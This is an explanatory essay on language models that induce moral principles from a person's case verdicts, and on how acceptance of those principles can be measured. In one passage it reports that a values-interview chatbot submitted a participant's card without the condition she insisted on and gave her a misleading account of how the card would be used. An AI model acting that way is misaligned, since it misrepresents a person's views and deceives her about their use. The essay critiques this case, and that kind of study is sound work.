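# Showing people the moral principles induced from their own case judgments

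## From case verdicts to a principle shown back

A large language model can read a person's judgments about particular moral situations (this lie was fine, that broken promise was not), write a general principle that fits them, and ask her whether she agrees with it. The principle may be one she had never thought of. She can accept it, reject it, reword it, or change one of her original judgments. The procedure appeals to anyone who wants a short statement of what a person values, since people can often judge a case without being able to state the rule they used.

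Moral philosophers have long proposed principles, tested them on cases, and revised either the principle or their judgment of the case when the two disagreed. They call the state in which principles and case judgments fit each other reflective equilibrium, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, pursuing it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. The new element is that a machine writes the principle from a person's case judgments, and that person has to say whether it is hers.

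### Reflective equilibrium

The idea came to ethics from the theory of inference. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman asked what could justify the rules people use to reason from past observations to future ones. He thought the search for an outside guarantee was hopeless, and that rules and particular inferences could only support each other. People change a rule when it yields a conclusion nobody will accept, and they drop an inference when it breaks a rule nobody will give up. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, takes Goodman's main point to be that philosophers should draw a less strict line between justifying inductive rules and describing how people ordinarily, and reliably, reason.

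John Rawls cited those pages of Goodman when he gave reflective equilibrium its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He started from what he called considered judgments, which a person makes confidently, calmly, and with nothing to gain from the answer. In section 9, he set out to describe a person's sense of justice by finding principles that, if she applied them conscientiously to the facts, would lead her to the judgments she actually makes. He compared this to a linguist's work. A native speaker of English can hear that a sentence is malformed without knowing which rule it breaks. The linguist looks for explicit rules that sort sentences as the speaker does, and those rules go far beyond anything the speaker could state. Rawls expected moral principles to go beyond everyday maxims in the same way.

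Rawls himself noted that the comparison fails at one point, because moral judgments can change when people see the principles behind them. Learning the grammar of her own language will probably not much change a speaker's sense of which sentences sound right, and planets certainly do not change course because an astronomer dislikes the true account of their motion. But a person who meets an appealing account of his own sense of justice, Rawls wrote, "may well revise his judgments to conform to its principles", even where the account does not quite fit. He is most likely to do so when he can find an explanation for the mismatch that makes him distrust his original judgment. He may even want to change judgments that the principles fit perfectly, because knowing the rule prompts further thoughts. Rawls did not treat these changes as interference. He held that the best account of a person's sense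 of justice is the one that matches his judgments after he has weighed several proposed conceptions and has either revised his judgments or stood by them.

Narrow and wide reflective equilibrium differ in how many moral conceptions a person considers. In the narrow kind, she considers only those that more or less match the judgments she already has, so the result describes her moral outlook roughly as it stands, with some irregularities smoothed out. In the wide kind, she considers every conception to which she might plausibly conform her judgments, along with the philosophical arguments for each, and her outlook may change radically. Rawls thought moral philosophy should aim at the wide kind, but he doubted that anyone could reach it and settled for comparing his own theory with a few familiar rivals.

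Norman Daniels later gave the formal definitions of the two versions that most writers use. Narrow equilibrium is an ordered pair of a person's considered judgments at a given time and a set of principles that systematises them economically. Wide equilibrium adds a third member, the background theories that support those principles over their rivals, such as a theory of what persons are or of what morality is for. *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (Daniels, 2010; first published 1979) explains that if a moral theory consists only of judgments and the principles that generate them, the question of what justifies it becomes intractable unless one grants the judgments a privileged status. So Daniels required the background theories to rest on something other than the judgments that the principles already account for.

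Mikhail complains that Daniels changed the subject. For Rawls, both kinds of equilibrium belonged to the study of an aspect of human psychology, in which the theorist observes other people's moral views and sets out their structure. Daniels separated wide equilibrium from psychology and made it a matter of which principles to accept. The same distinction applies to a principle that a machine derives from someone's answers, which could be a finding about her moral views or a proposal for her to consider, even if the wording is identical.

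### The loop, step by step

The first step of the loop is to collect case verdicts, which are a person's judgments that an act in one described situation is right, wrong or permissible. Suppose a woman called Ana judges four cases. She thinks she may break a promise to a friend in order to drive a stranger to hospital, and may lie to a dying relative who has said she wants no bad news. She thinks she may not lie to a customer about a faulty product to spare herself embarrassment, or break a promise to a colleague for a better-paid shift.

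Someone still has to choose which judgments to include. A designer who followed Rawls would ask Ana how sure she was of each answer and discard the hesitant ones. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that this looks self-defeating if the aim is to describe someone's moral capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person with certain far-right commitments who also feels a weak, ill-defined pull towards equality. Filtering for confidence would remove the judgments that reflection might have strengthened. Ana is firm about all four of her answers, so this filter would keep them all.

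The second step is induction. A language model (call it the extracting model) reads the verdicts and writes a general statement from which they follow, which is an induced principle. At least two short ones are available:

- Principle S: you may lie or break a promise to prevent serious suffering.
- Principle C: you may lie or break a promise when the person affected would accept it if they knew why.

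Each principle must be read as giving the only condition under which lying or breaking a promise is allowed. Otherwise, neither would rule out the lie to the customer or the broken promise to the colleague. Read this way, they agree with Ana and with each other on every case she has judged.

| Case | Ana's verdict | Principle S | Principle C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break a promise to a friend to drive a stranger to hospital | Permissible | Permits: the stranger may be in serious danger | Permits: the friend would understand |
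| Lie to a dying relative who wants no bad news | Permissible | Permits: the truth would cause her anguish | Permits: she asked for it |
| Lie to a customer about a faulty product to avoid embarrassment | Wrong | Forbids: embarrassment is not serious suffering | Forbids: the customer would object |
| Break a promise to a colleague for a better-paid shift | Wrong | Forbids: no serious suffering at stake | Forbids: the colleague would object |
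| Tell a comforting lie to a patient who has asked for the truth | Not yet asked | Permits | Forbids |

S and C give different verdicts in the last row. S permits the comforting lie because it would spare the patient serious suffering, while C forbids it because the patient has asked for the truth and would not accept the lie.

No finite list of verdicts determines a single principle. Let a principle *P* be a function that assigns "permissible" or "wrong" to every case *c*, and let *v(c)* be Ana's verdict on *c*. *P* fits if *P(c) = v(c)* for every case she has judged. Two principles *P* and *Q* are equally fitting if both fit but *P(d) ≠ Q(d)* for some further case *d*, which is then a diagnostic case for the pair. The patient is a diagnostic case for S and C. Asking Ana about him would break that tie, but others would remain. For example, the principle that one may lie or break a promise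 whenever one gains nothing by it also fits her four verdicts and agrees with S about the patient, so her answer would not distinguish it from S.

This matters because principles are supposed to apply beyond the cases they came from. According to *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, which ties the comparison with grammar to the narrow kind of equilibrium, the principles extend a person's judgments beyond the areas where she was initially confident. Ana's verdicts leave that extension open.

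The third step is to present the principle. Suppose the extracting model has written S, and Ana reads something like "Your answers suggest that you think lying is acceptable when it prevents serious suffering." She does not see C, although it matches her existing judgments just as well as S does, so she sees less than Rawls had in mind even for narrow equilibrium. To approach wide equilibrium, she would need to see C, some principles that do not fit her verdicts, and the arguments for each. A designer could show her all this, but the conversation would be much longer.

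Fourth, she responds. She can accept S, and saying so is an endorsement. She can also reject it or edit it, say by adding "unless the person has asked for the truth". The option to edit matters because without it she could only accept or reject the principle as written, and any finer adjustment would have to come from Ana. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, describes a similar imbalance in Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticizes its own answers using a written list of principles. Brophy thinks the method resembles the search for wide equilibrium but lacks a way for the outcome to change the principles. Human interviewers have allowed this kind of revision. For a study of social disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit presented their own theory to the people they interviewed and revised it in response to what they heard.

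The fifth step, revision, comes when a principle someone has endorsed conflicts with one of their verdicts. Ana has accepted S, but when asked about the patient, she thinks the lie would be wrong. Either she narrows S or she decides that the lie is acceptable after all. Philosophers disagree about which should give way. Catherine Elgin gives the commitments a person starts with a presumption in their favour, partly because a set of views can be coherent only because it ignores whatever counts against it. Michael DePaul gives them no such priority, and allows for something like a conversion, in which a person ends up with views quite discontinuous with her earlier ones. Whatever Ana decides, her new set of verdicts can go back to the extracting model for another round. Rawls suspected that the starting judgments, or the course of reflection itself, might affect where such a process ends, and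 philosophers have since explored this question with formal models.

### What a "yes" can mean

When Ana says yes to S, she may be answering any of three questions. The first is whether she already holds S. If her verdicts came from something like S all along, and she now sees it written down, her yes is recognition, and it is true or false as a report about her. The second is whether she will hold S from now on. If she had no settled view about what excuses a lie, found S attractive and took it up, her yes is adoption, and seeing S caused the change. The third is whether she ought to hold S, which is a question of justification.

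Someone may recognise a principle as their own and be appalled by it: "yes, that is how I've been judging people, and I should stop." A no is therefore ambiguous too, since it can mean "that isn't what I think" or "that is what I think and I don't like it". In the second case, a loop that sends the model back to find a better fit will do the wrong thing. Someone may also adopt, for good reasons, a principle they never held before, as people do when a book changes their minds.

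People may also have no principle to recognise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes judgments, which are views a person actually holds, from principles, which are candidate representations of her outlook. It reports some philosophers' concern that members of the general public may have no moral principles, or may have conflicting ones. If Ana judged the cases of the friend, the relative, the customer and the colleague each on its own merits, S is a fair summary of her verdicts, but she didn't believe S when she gave them. People hold views at every level of generality, though, so S becomes one of her judgments once she endorses it, and her endorsement can help to make S an accurate account of her views.

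Justification does not follow from either of the other two. T. M. Scanlon, who defends reflective equilibrium, grants that a well-informed person may search for it conscientiously and still not be justified in accepting the principles she ends up with. Critics go further and doubt that coherence among a person's opinions is evidence of anything. Ana's yes rests on less than a conscientious search. The extracting model wrote S to fit her four verdicts, so the fit adds nothing to whatever support the verdicts already had. Daniels demands independent support to avoid this circularity, and one round of the loop, with one principle and no arguments, does not provide it.

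### Two readings of the loop

On one reading, the loop helps Ana reflect. She can judge cases but, like the native speaker, cannot easily say how she does it. The extracting model does the linguist's work and produces a principle for her to check. François Schroeter traces this kind of exercise back to Socrates, who helped his pupils turn half-formed hunches into explicit beliefs they could endorse or correct. Schroeter thinks the exercise is valuable even if it never leads to a stable theory. If Ana changes her mind about a case after reading S, she is doing what Rawls expected reflective people to do. She has the final say at every step and can reject S.

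On the other reading, the loop influences Ana. Her verdicts fit both S and C, and the extracting model selected S. Its training, its instructions or the order of the cases may have tilted it that way, and none of these was part of Ana's outlook. She can't detect this by checking S against her own answers, because C would have passed the same check. She accepts S, and a week later, when a patient asks a direct question, she thinks of suffering before she thinks of what the patient asked for. Had she read C, she might have thought of them in the opposite order and been just as sure that the principle was her own.

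Both readings predict that she will say yes and allow that she may then revise some verdicts to fit the principle. They differ on what she would have thought about the patient if the model had shown her the other principle, or none.

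## How a language model turns verdicts into a principle

The best-documented method for getting principles out of judgments comes from work on chatbots. Developers train and rank models using large numbers of pairwise preferences, in which someone reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. These choices usually come without reasons, which Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) tried to supply in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. Their method works backwards from the judgments to a written list of principles (a "constitution") like the one Constitutional AI starts from.

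Let *v* be a person's original choices, and let *v_L* be the choices a language model makes when told to follow a list of principles *L*. The task is to find the list of at most *n* principles for which *v_L* matches *v* as often as possible. This objective doesn't include the person's reasoning, so a list scores well if it leads the model to reproduce her choices, even if she made them for other reasons.

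Findeis and colleagues worked with choices between texts, but their procedure also applies to moral verdicts if each principle yields "permissible" or "wrong" instead of "first answer" or "second answer". So Ana's verdicts on the friend, the relative, the customer and the colleague can go through the same five steps.

### Writing and thinning out the candidates

In the first step, the extracting model reads one choice at a time and proposes rules that might explain it. The standard prompt asks for the "most likely rules", each in ten words or fewer. A second prompt tells the model that the annotator was looking for bad answers. This is usually untrue, but Findeis and colleagues found it hard to get rules about both good and bad traits from a single prompt.

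Ana said she may break a promise to a friend to drive a stranger to hospital. The model might explain this with the stranger's suffering, the friend's likely understanding, or the idea that saving a life comes before keeping one's word, none of which Ana mentioned. The word limit also affects the wording. Principle S, "Lie or break promises only to prevent serious suffering", fits easily. Principle C has to be shortened to "Lie or break promises only if the person would accept", which drops "if they knew why". Without that clause, it is unclear whether C covers a friend who has been stood up and doesn't yet know about the stranger.

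Because the model reads one verdict at a time, it also never has to produce a rule that covers all four. Findeis and colleagues showed a model five choices at once. The match with the original choices improved on two of their four test datasets and got worse on the other two.

The first step produces a set of sentences, many of them near-duplicates. In the second step, an embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard algorithm, k-means, then uses these lists to sort the sentences into groups, whose number the designer chooses in advance. In the third step, the software picks one sentence at random from each group and discards the rest.

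The random draw within each group is the simplest way for two runs on the same verdicts to end differently. "Spare a dying person anguish" and "Respect a dying person's wishes" both explain Ana's verdict on the relative, and their wording is similar enough that they could land in one group. If they do, the draw decides whether the idea behind S or the idea behind C goes forward. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025), a follow-up study, criticises this step because a poor sentence can end up representing a whole group. One rule the method produced favoured answers that engage with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. To fix this, the follow-up changed the first prompt so that the model writes more general rules.

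Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, replaced the random draw with a summary. Their software takes the five sentences nearest the centre of each group and has a model summarise them in a new sentence, which may not appear in any of the original explanations.

### Testing and filtering

The fourth step checks the surviving rules against the person's choices. A model reads each rule next to each case and reports which way the rule points, or that it does not apply. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, a group that includes Findeis, define two measures on these votes:

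- **Coverage** is the share of cases to which the rule applies.
- **Accuracy** is the share of those cases on which the rule's vote matches the person's choice.

If the model reads S and C the way they are read in the earlier table, both score 4 out of 4 on coverage and on accuracy. The rule "you may lie to a dying relative who wants no bad news" also has perfect accuracy, but its coverage is 1 out of 4.

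The fifth step discards rules that apply to less than 10% of the cases, ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top few. With four verdicts, a rule that applies to even one case passes the threshold, because one case is 25%. S and C tie at +4, so the reading of a single case can change which ranks first. Ana's case doesn't say how ill the stranger is. If the testing model judges that "serious suffering" doesn't apply to him, S drops to +3 and C ranks first. If it instead judges that nobody can tell what the friend would accept, C drops and S ranks first. The testing prompt tells the model to vote on every rule "even if you are unsure", so the score doesn't show which votes were uncertain.

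The person's choices do constrain the result, though. Findeis and colleagues built a set of 30 comparisons in which the "annotator" preferred false answers to true ones, useless to helpful and rude to polite. Without any principles, GPT-3.5-Turbo matched none of these choices. When given the list extracted from them, it matched 84% on average over six runs. When the researchers skipped the testing and filtering and picked rules at random, the figure fell to 31%. All these figures come from the same 30 comparisons that produced the lists, but it's still clear that the method can recover preferences opposite to the model's own, and that most of the improvement comes from testing and filtering the rules.

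How well the principles work also depends on the model that follows them. Findeis and colleagues reversed ordinary human preferences and had GPT-4o extract principles from the reversed data. Given those principles, GPT-4o matched 66% of new reversed choices. GPT-3.5-Turbo matched 39% with the same principles, hardly better than its 36% with no principles.

If several rules survive, there must be a way to resolve conflicts between them. Suppose the final list contains S, C and the rule about gaining nothing, all of which fit Ana's verdicts. Only C forbids the comforting lie to the patient, so a majority vote permits it. A priority rule follows the most accurate principle that applies, but these three are equally accurate, so the answer depends on which comes first. A language model that reads the whole list could either permit or forbid the lie.

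To measure how much the method of applying principles matters, Clifford and colleagues kept the list of principles fixed and compared a language model that read the whole list with a plain majority vote. They tested each of three datasets of choices between chatbot answers with each of six language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for 18 combinations. The two methods gave the same answer on 73.4% of new comparisons, where coin tosses would give about 50%. Neither matched the human choices very well, with the model agreeing on 64.5% and the majority vote on 60.7%.

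A refinement, ICAI+, drops weak rules early and rewrites middling ones using examples they predicted correctly and incorrectly. With it, agreement between the two ways of applying the list rose to 78.4%, and their match with the human choices became nearly equal, at 65.5% and 64.6%. The rewritten rules often include exceptions, such as giving concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity". This wouldn't help with Ana, because S and C match all four of her verdicts, so there are no errors to correct.

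Ana supplied the verdicts, and the table lists what she did not supply.

| Point in the pipeline | What gets settled there | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for candidate rules | Their length, form and generality | The designer |
| Writing the candidates | Which features of a case might explain the verdict | The extracting model |
| Grouping | Which rules count as the same idea | The embedding model, with a number of groups set by the designer |
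| Sampling | Which wording stands for the group | Chance, or a model that writes a summary |
| Testing | Whether a rule applies to a case, and which way it points | The model that reads the rule |
| Filtering | How to weigh breadth against mistakes, and how many rules to keep | The designer's formula |
| Combining | Which rule wins in a conflict | A voting rule, or the model that reads the list |

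### Different principles, same fit

Findeis and colleagues also extracted principles for individuals, which is closest to Ana's situation. They studied two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers, one with 12 recorded choices and one with 9. For each user, they generated lists of three principles in six separate runs, using a prompt that asked for very specific rules.

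For the first user, one run reproduced all 12 choices and the other five reproduced 11 each, but the runs produced very different lists of principles. The best list favoured answers that avoid anachronisms, leave out remarks about exercise and give context on the word "plagiarism". Another favoured clear explanations, help with a joke's wordplay and an accurate timeline of the Beatles. Results for the second user were steadier. All three lists that Findeis and colleagues print for this user begin with a rule against abrupt or incomplete endings. The output seems to depend on the run more for some people than for others, but two people are too few to say by how much.

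The gain from these lists was also small. With no information about either user, GPT-4o matched 10 of the first user's 12 choices and 8 of the second user's 9. When given each user's own principles, it matched on average about one more choice for the first user and half a choice more for the second. Because there were so few choices, Findeis and colleagues tested the principles on the same choices used to generate them.

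Clifford and colleagues did test on new choices, and their full results show that a good fit can be misleading. In one of the 18 combinations, which used DeepSeek v3.1, the unrefined rules on the final list had a median accuracy of 100% on the data that produced them, but their median coverage was 0.4%, or about two of 520 comparisons. On new comparisons, their median accuracy was about 60%. A rule that fits all four of Ana's verdicts has been tested on about as few cases.

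Different models also read the same rule differently. Clifford and colleagues gave the same principles to all six models. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a comparison, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72.2% of the time, or 73.0% for the refined principles. When the same model read the same principle twice, the figure was 80.5%, so about a fifth of the votes flipped. That is enough to reorder S and C between runs.

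The gap between 73% and 81% may overstate how much the choice of model matters. With the unrefined principles, the pairs formed by DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed 78% to 80% of the time, close to the 81% for one model run twice. Pairs that included GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed only 65% to 67% of the time. The margins of error are wide, but it looks as though a designer who uses a stronger model would see more variation from rerunning it than switching to another strong model would add.

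Two models that agree on how to read a given rule may still come up with different rules. Clifford and colleagues ran the extraction with DeepSeek v3.1 and with GPT-4o mini on PRISM, a dataset of conversations, many of them about values and controversial subjects. The two lists matched new choices almost equally well, 65.7% against 66.0%. DeepSeek's list included understanding the user's concern and attending to relationships, while GPT-4o mini's included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow. The researchers picked this pair because the scores were so close, so the example shows that different lists can fit equally well, but not how often they do.

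Findeis and colleagues had already warned that a well-performing principle need not be one that the annotator used. They call this the Rashomon effect, a term from the statistician Leo Breiman. Some of their own results are hard to explain otherwise. On ordinary human preferences, the best-scoring list began with a rule to select the answer that "includes redundant information", and rules favouring wordy or redundant answers turned up in three of six runs. The annotators probably weren't looking for redundancy. Perhaps they liked thorough answers, which tend to repeat themselves. A person who read that rule would very likely reject it, although it predicts her choices better than chance.

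### Asking for the reason

One remedy is to ask people to explain their choices. Bell and colleagues give an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators did this. A user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In the first answer, the chatbot says that it doesn't speak that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The annotator preferred the second, longer answer, in which the chatbot says that it doesn't know the words "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for more context.

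The annotator's written explanation was about tone: the first answer seemed a little snarky, and asking for English seemed dismissive. Anyone who saw only the choice might conclude instead that the annotator likes detailed answers.

The same question would probably separate S from C. If Ana explained her verdict on the relative with "she told us she didn't want to know", a model would have good grounds for writing C, and if she said "it would have terrified her", S. This assumes that the reason she gives is the one that moved her. It also leaves the model to turn her remark into a general rule, and Bell and colleagues accept that several sets of principles may still fit. (Other methods interview people about their reasons at length or infer their values from past chats.)

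The researchers' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, draws half of its principles from annotators' explanations of their choices and half from PRISM participants' written statements about how AI should behave in general. The researchers compared the resulting ten principles with ten from their replication of Inverse Constitutional AI, which used only the annotators' choices. They recruited 101 people and split them between two surveys.

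In the first survey, 51 people saw both lists side by side. Forty-one preferred the grounded list for themselves and ten preferred the other. When asked which should govern AI behaviour for the US population, 40 chose the grounded list, ten chose the other, and one had no preference. Forty-three rated the grounded list higher on moral grounding, and two rated the other higher.

In the second survey, 50 people each rated six individual principles, three from each list, and the advantage disappeared. On a five-point scale of personal agreement, the principles inferred from choices alone averaged 4.57 and the grounded ones 4.44, a difference within the margin of error. The ungrounded principles also scored slightly higher on all seven other qualities, including clarity and fairness, but most of these differences were too small to be significant.

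Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a set of principles as a whole. They may be right, but the two lists also differed in subject. The ungrounded list is almost entirely about style ("Use clear structure with paragraphs and elaboration"), while the grounded one also includes instructions to be impartial and to avoid false or harmful information. Much of that guidance probably came from the PRISM statements. People may have preferred the grounded list because it mentioned ethics, so the survey can't show that annotators' reasons made the difference.

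The people in these surveys also hadn't made the choices or written the statements behind the lists, so their answers don't show whether a principle captured anyone's reasons. They still gave the principles more than four points out of five, so people can readily agree with a principle that has no connection to them. Bell and colleagues call their lists candidates that the stakeholders concerned should discuss and ratify before anyone trains a model on them.

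Unlike them, Ana would be judging a sentence drawn from her own verdicts. The software could show her how many of those verdicts the sentence covers and whether a second run gave the same result. Findeis and colleagues' software shows a warning with every list it generates, to stop users from reading the list as an account of how the annotator reasoned. Ana gets no such warning with S, though it is only one of several sentences that fit her verdicts.

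## How often people accept the principle, and what acceptance shows

Most people who are shown a language model's description of their values say that it fits. In one trial with 500 Americans, about nine in ten did. We would therefore expect Ana to accept S, and how much her acceptance shows depends on what else she would have accepted.

### Values cards written in an interview

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) report that trial in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They recruited a sample that matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation, and asked how ChatGPT should respond to a difficult question from a user. Each participant picked one of three questions: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave and do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

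A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participants. People usually open with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot asked when they had lived by the value behind it, or whom they admired for doing so, and what they or that person had paid attention to. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things someone pays attention to when choosing, because attending to them is part of living well and not just a means to something else. When Ana lied to her dying relative, she might have been watching for signs of fear, or trying to honour exactly what the relative had asked for. These would count as two different values, though Ana might call both kindness.

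The model uses the answers to write a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. A card is looser than an induced principle because it doesn't sort acts into permissible and wrong. But both methods end with a model turning a person's particular answers into a general statement, which the person then accepts or rejects as her own.

Participants could keep editing the card until they were satisfied. About 97% arrived at a card, and the median participant finished the whole process in 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented.

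Letting participants edit the drafts is good for them but makes the acceptance rate harder to interpret. Someone who sent back two drafts and accepted the third counts the same as someone who accepted the first, so the rate doesn't measure how well the model understood people before they corrected it. The survey question was also broad, asking whether the values participants "submitted and voted for" expressed what they cared about. In the votes, participants judged whether a fictional person in a generated story had become wiser after moving from one value to another. Some of the values in those stories came from other people's interviews.

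In one published transcript, a card was submitted despite a participant's objections. She began by writing that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder. After some questions about her own life, the chatbot showed her a card called "Religious Adherence", with an instruction for ChatGPT to help users keep to their religious beliefs. She agreed, as long as the user was a Christian, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate hers. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with everyone. When she still said no, it asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot then thanked her for submitting her value, although the card did not include that condition.

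The chatbot also told her something misleading. Klingefjord and colleagues combine the cards into a "moral graph", a map of which values participants consider wiser than others, which they intend as a target for training models. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, a post by the organisation that ran the trial, describes the aim as one model that people across ideologies and cultures can consider wise. The participant had refused to endorse exactly that kind of use. Klingefjord and colleagues cite her interview as a success because it got from a slogan to the value underneath. One transcript can't show how often this happens, but the acceptance rate wouldn't reveal it even if it were common.

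They also had a language model rate how ideological each person's opening answer was, and found no correlation between that rating and how well represented the person later felt. They take this as evidence that the interview works for people who start with slogans. They may be right, but nearly everyone agreed that they felt well represented, so a correlation would be hard to detect.

The Meaning Alignment Institute makes a stronger claim, that people endorsed the cards as representing what they cared about "even more than their prior responses". The survey question about submitted values doesn't cover that comparison. Still, the claim is plausible and would not be very surprising, since participants typed their prior responses as a first reaction to a stranger's problem and got their cards after several minutes of questions about their own lives.

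In the same post, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, which makes the 89.1% harder to interpret. A participant may have found words for something she already thought, which would be recognition. Or she may have made up her mind during the interview, with the chatbot choosing the questions and writing the summary, which would be closer to adoption. She would accept the card in both cases, so her acceptance doesn't show which one happened.

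### Profiles inferred from a month of chat

The chatbot in that trial asked people about their values, whereas Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tried to infer them from small talk. They recruited twenty people in their twenties through personal and professional networks. For about a month, the participants chatted with "Day", a chatbot that behaved like a friend and had no instructions to ask about values, sending an average of 159 messages each. They also filled in a 57-question survey by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which measures 19 values such as achievement, tradition and personal security. A language model then read each person's chats and answered the same survey on their behalf.

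After a long interview in which they inspected what the model had inferred about them, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values. This is the study's headline result, but it concerns AI in general, and a participant could agree while thinking the model had misunderstood her. A more direct result is that 18 of the 20 agreed that a map of topics drawn from their chats represented their values accurately.

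The result was different when participants had an alternative. Each of them saw two unlabelled charts of the 19 values, one based on their own survey answers and one on the model's, and chose the one that represented them better. Fifteen chose the survey chart. If they had all been guessing, at least 15 would have chosen it only about 2% of the time. The two results show that people can be content with a model's account of them and still prefer another when they see both. They don't show exactly how much an alternative lowers acceptance, because one result is about a topic map and the other is about a value chart.

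The survey chart had an advantage because the participants judging it had supplied its answers, but five still preferred the model's chart. One found that she had misread some of the survey questions. Another, who is Korean, thought that Korean respondents tend to pick the middle of the scale, and that the model's answers on her behalf were more opinionated than her own.

Across all the questions, the model gave the same answer as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. For comparison, two people picking answers at random would land within a point of each other 44% of the time. Participants could read the model's reasons for each answer, and several kinds of mistake came up:

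- The model treated silence as indifference. It gave a PhD student 2 out of 6 for wanting his country to be secure and stable, because he had never talked about it. He had given himself a 5.
- It built too much on one remark. Another student had mentioned a cheap but good kebab, and the model used this as evidence that he didn't care about being wealthy.
- It confused private shame with concern about public image. A woman had told Day that she existed "as if I'm embarrassed to exist", so the model gave her 6 out of 6 for wanting nobody ever to shame her. She gave herself a 3, because she doesn't really care what other people think.
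- It exaggerated. A man who liked provoking the chatbot to see how it would react got 5 out of 6 for wanting power over people. His own answer was 2.
- It missed connections that seemed obvious to the person. One participant had talked about meditation and expected the model to see that he cared about nature.

The first of these mistakes is especially likely with an induced principle, because the principle also covers cases Ana has never judged, such as the patient who asks for the truth.

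The PhD student's reaction also shows a problem with using acceptance as a test. When he read the model's explanation for the 2, he said that it was "really true" and that he just didn't think about his country's security. Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, a tendency to defer to a machine, because a fluent explanation had led him to doubt a value he had reported holding. But another participant, who had given herself a 5 for caring about nature, seems to have sincerely reconsidered. She accepted the model's 2 as fair because she wasn't doing much about it. A count of acceptances would treat these two cases alike.

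### Descriptions that fit almost everyone

In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and then handed them all the same assessment, presented as if it were individual. The students generally thought it described them well. Psychologists now call people's readiness to see themselves in a vague and mostly flattering description the "Forer effect". People also tend to agree with statements put to them, whatever the content.

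Moral descriptions that most people would accept are particularly easy to write. If the extracting model had described Ana as someone who values honesty but knows when kindness matters more, she would probably have accepted the description. Most people who have ever lied to spare someone's feelings would accept it of themselves too. It is consistent with all four of her verdicts but doesn't predict any others.

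Researchers can estimate how common a moral concern is before telling anyone that they have it. *Research Report*, by Over and Greenberg, describes a free tool that works out a person's moral outlook from their judgments. The tool comes from Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes self-assessment tools. In the study behind it, 359 Americans each rated around 130 short scenarios from "not at all immoral" to "extremely immoral". Two language models scored how far each scenario involved dishonesty, disloyalty, abuse of power and so on, and a human settled their larger disagreements. The researchers then fitted a separate linear regression to each person's ratings and used the weights on 15 such dimensions as that person's profile.

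Over and Greenberg don't report whether people thought their profiles fit. They tested how well the profiles predicted each person's ratings, and found that they explained a median of 47% of the variation. The mean was lower, at 38%, so the method worked poorly for some people. The tool shows each user how well the profile captures her answers, which is useful information she wouldn't get from only being asked whether she agrees with it.

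A high acceptance rate may not mean that the principles are specific to the people who accept them. Dishonesty had a positive weight for 86% of participants, so the statement "dishonesty matters to your moral judgments" would be right for 86% of them by the tool's own standard, even if everyone were shown it regardless of their answers. Many of the remaining 14% would probably agree with it too, because the dimensions overlap and a weight of zero can mean that other dimensions already account for someone's dislike of lying.

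The same thing happens in Yun and colleagues' data. They report a statistic called weighted kappa alongside the raw agreement between the model and the participants. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce, given how often each side uses each answer, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Here are two of the 19 values:

| Value | Model within one point of the participant | Weighted kappa |
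|---|---|---|
| Freedom to develop one's own ideas | 74.6% | 0.01 |
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |

The model's answers were within a point of people's own more often for intellectual freedom than for humility (first column). But the model could tell participants apart on humility, which had the highest kappa of all 19 values. On intellectual freedom it did no better than chance, probably because nearly everyone in the group rated that value highly and the model did too.

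### Comparing with a foil

To find out whether people accept a principle because it describes them, a researcher can also show them foils, which are principles that don't come from their own verdicts. The simplest foil for Ana is a principle that the same extracting model, with the same prompt, induced from a stranger's verdicts. Ana shouldn't know which principle came from her own verdicts.

This produces two rates. Let *H* be the share of people who accept the principle induced from their own verdicts, and *F* the share who accept a foil. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, combines them into a single measure of discrimination:

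*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The idea is that every principle gives a reader some sense of fit, and she accepts it if that sense exceeds her threshold. Some people have a low threshold and accept nearly everything, which raises both *H* and *F* but leaves *d′* unchanged. The statistic *d′* measures, in standard deviations, how much better people's own principles seem to fit than the foils do on average.

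Suppose that in one study 85% of people accept their own principle and 70% accept a stranger's. Then *d′* = 1.04 − 0.52, or about 0.5. If in another study 60% accept their own and 10% accept a stranger's, then *d′* = 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. The extracting model in the second study has the lower acceptance rate, but it is much better at writing principles that people can tell from a stranger's.

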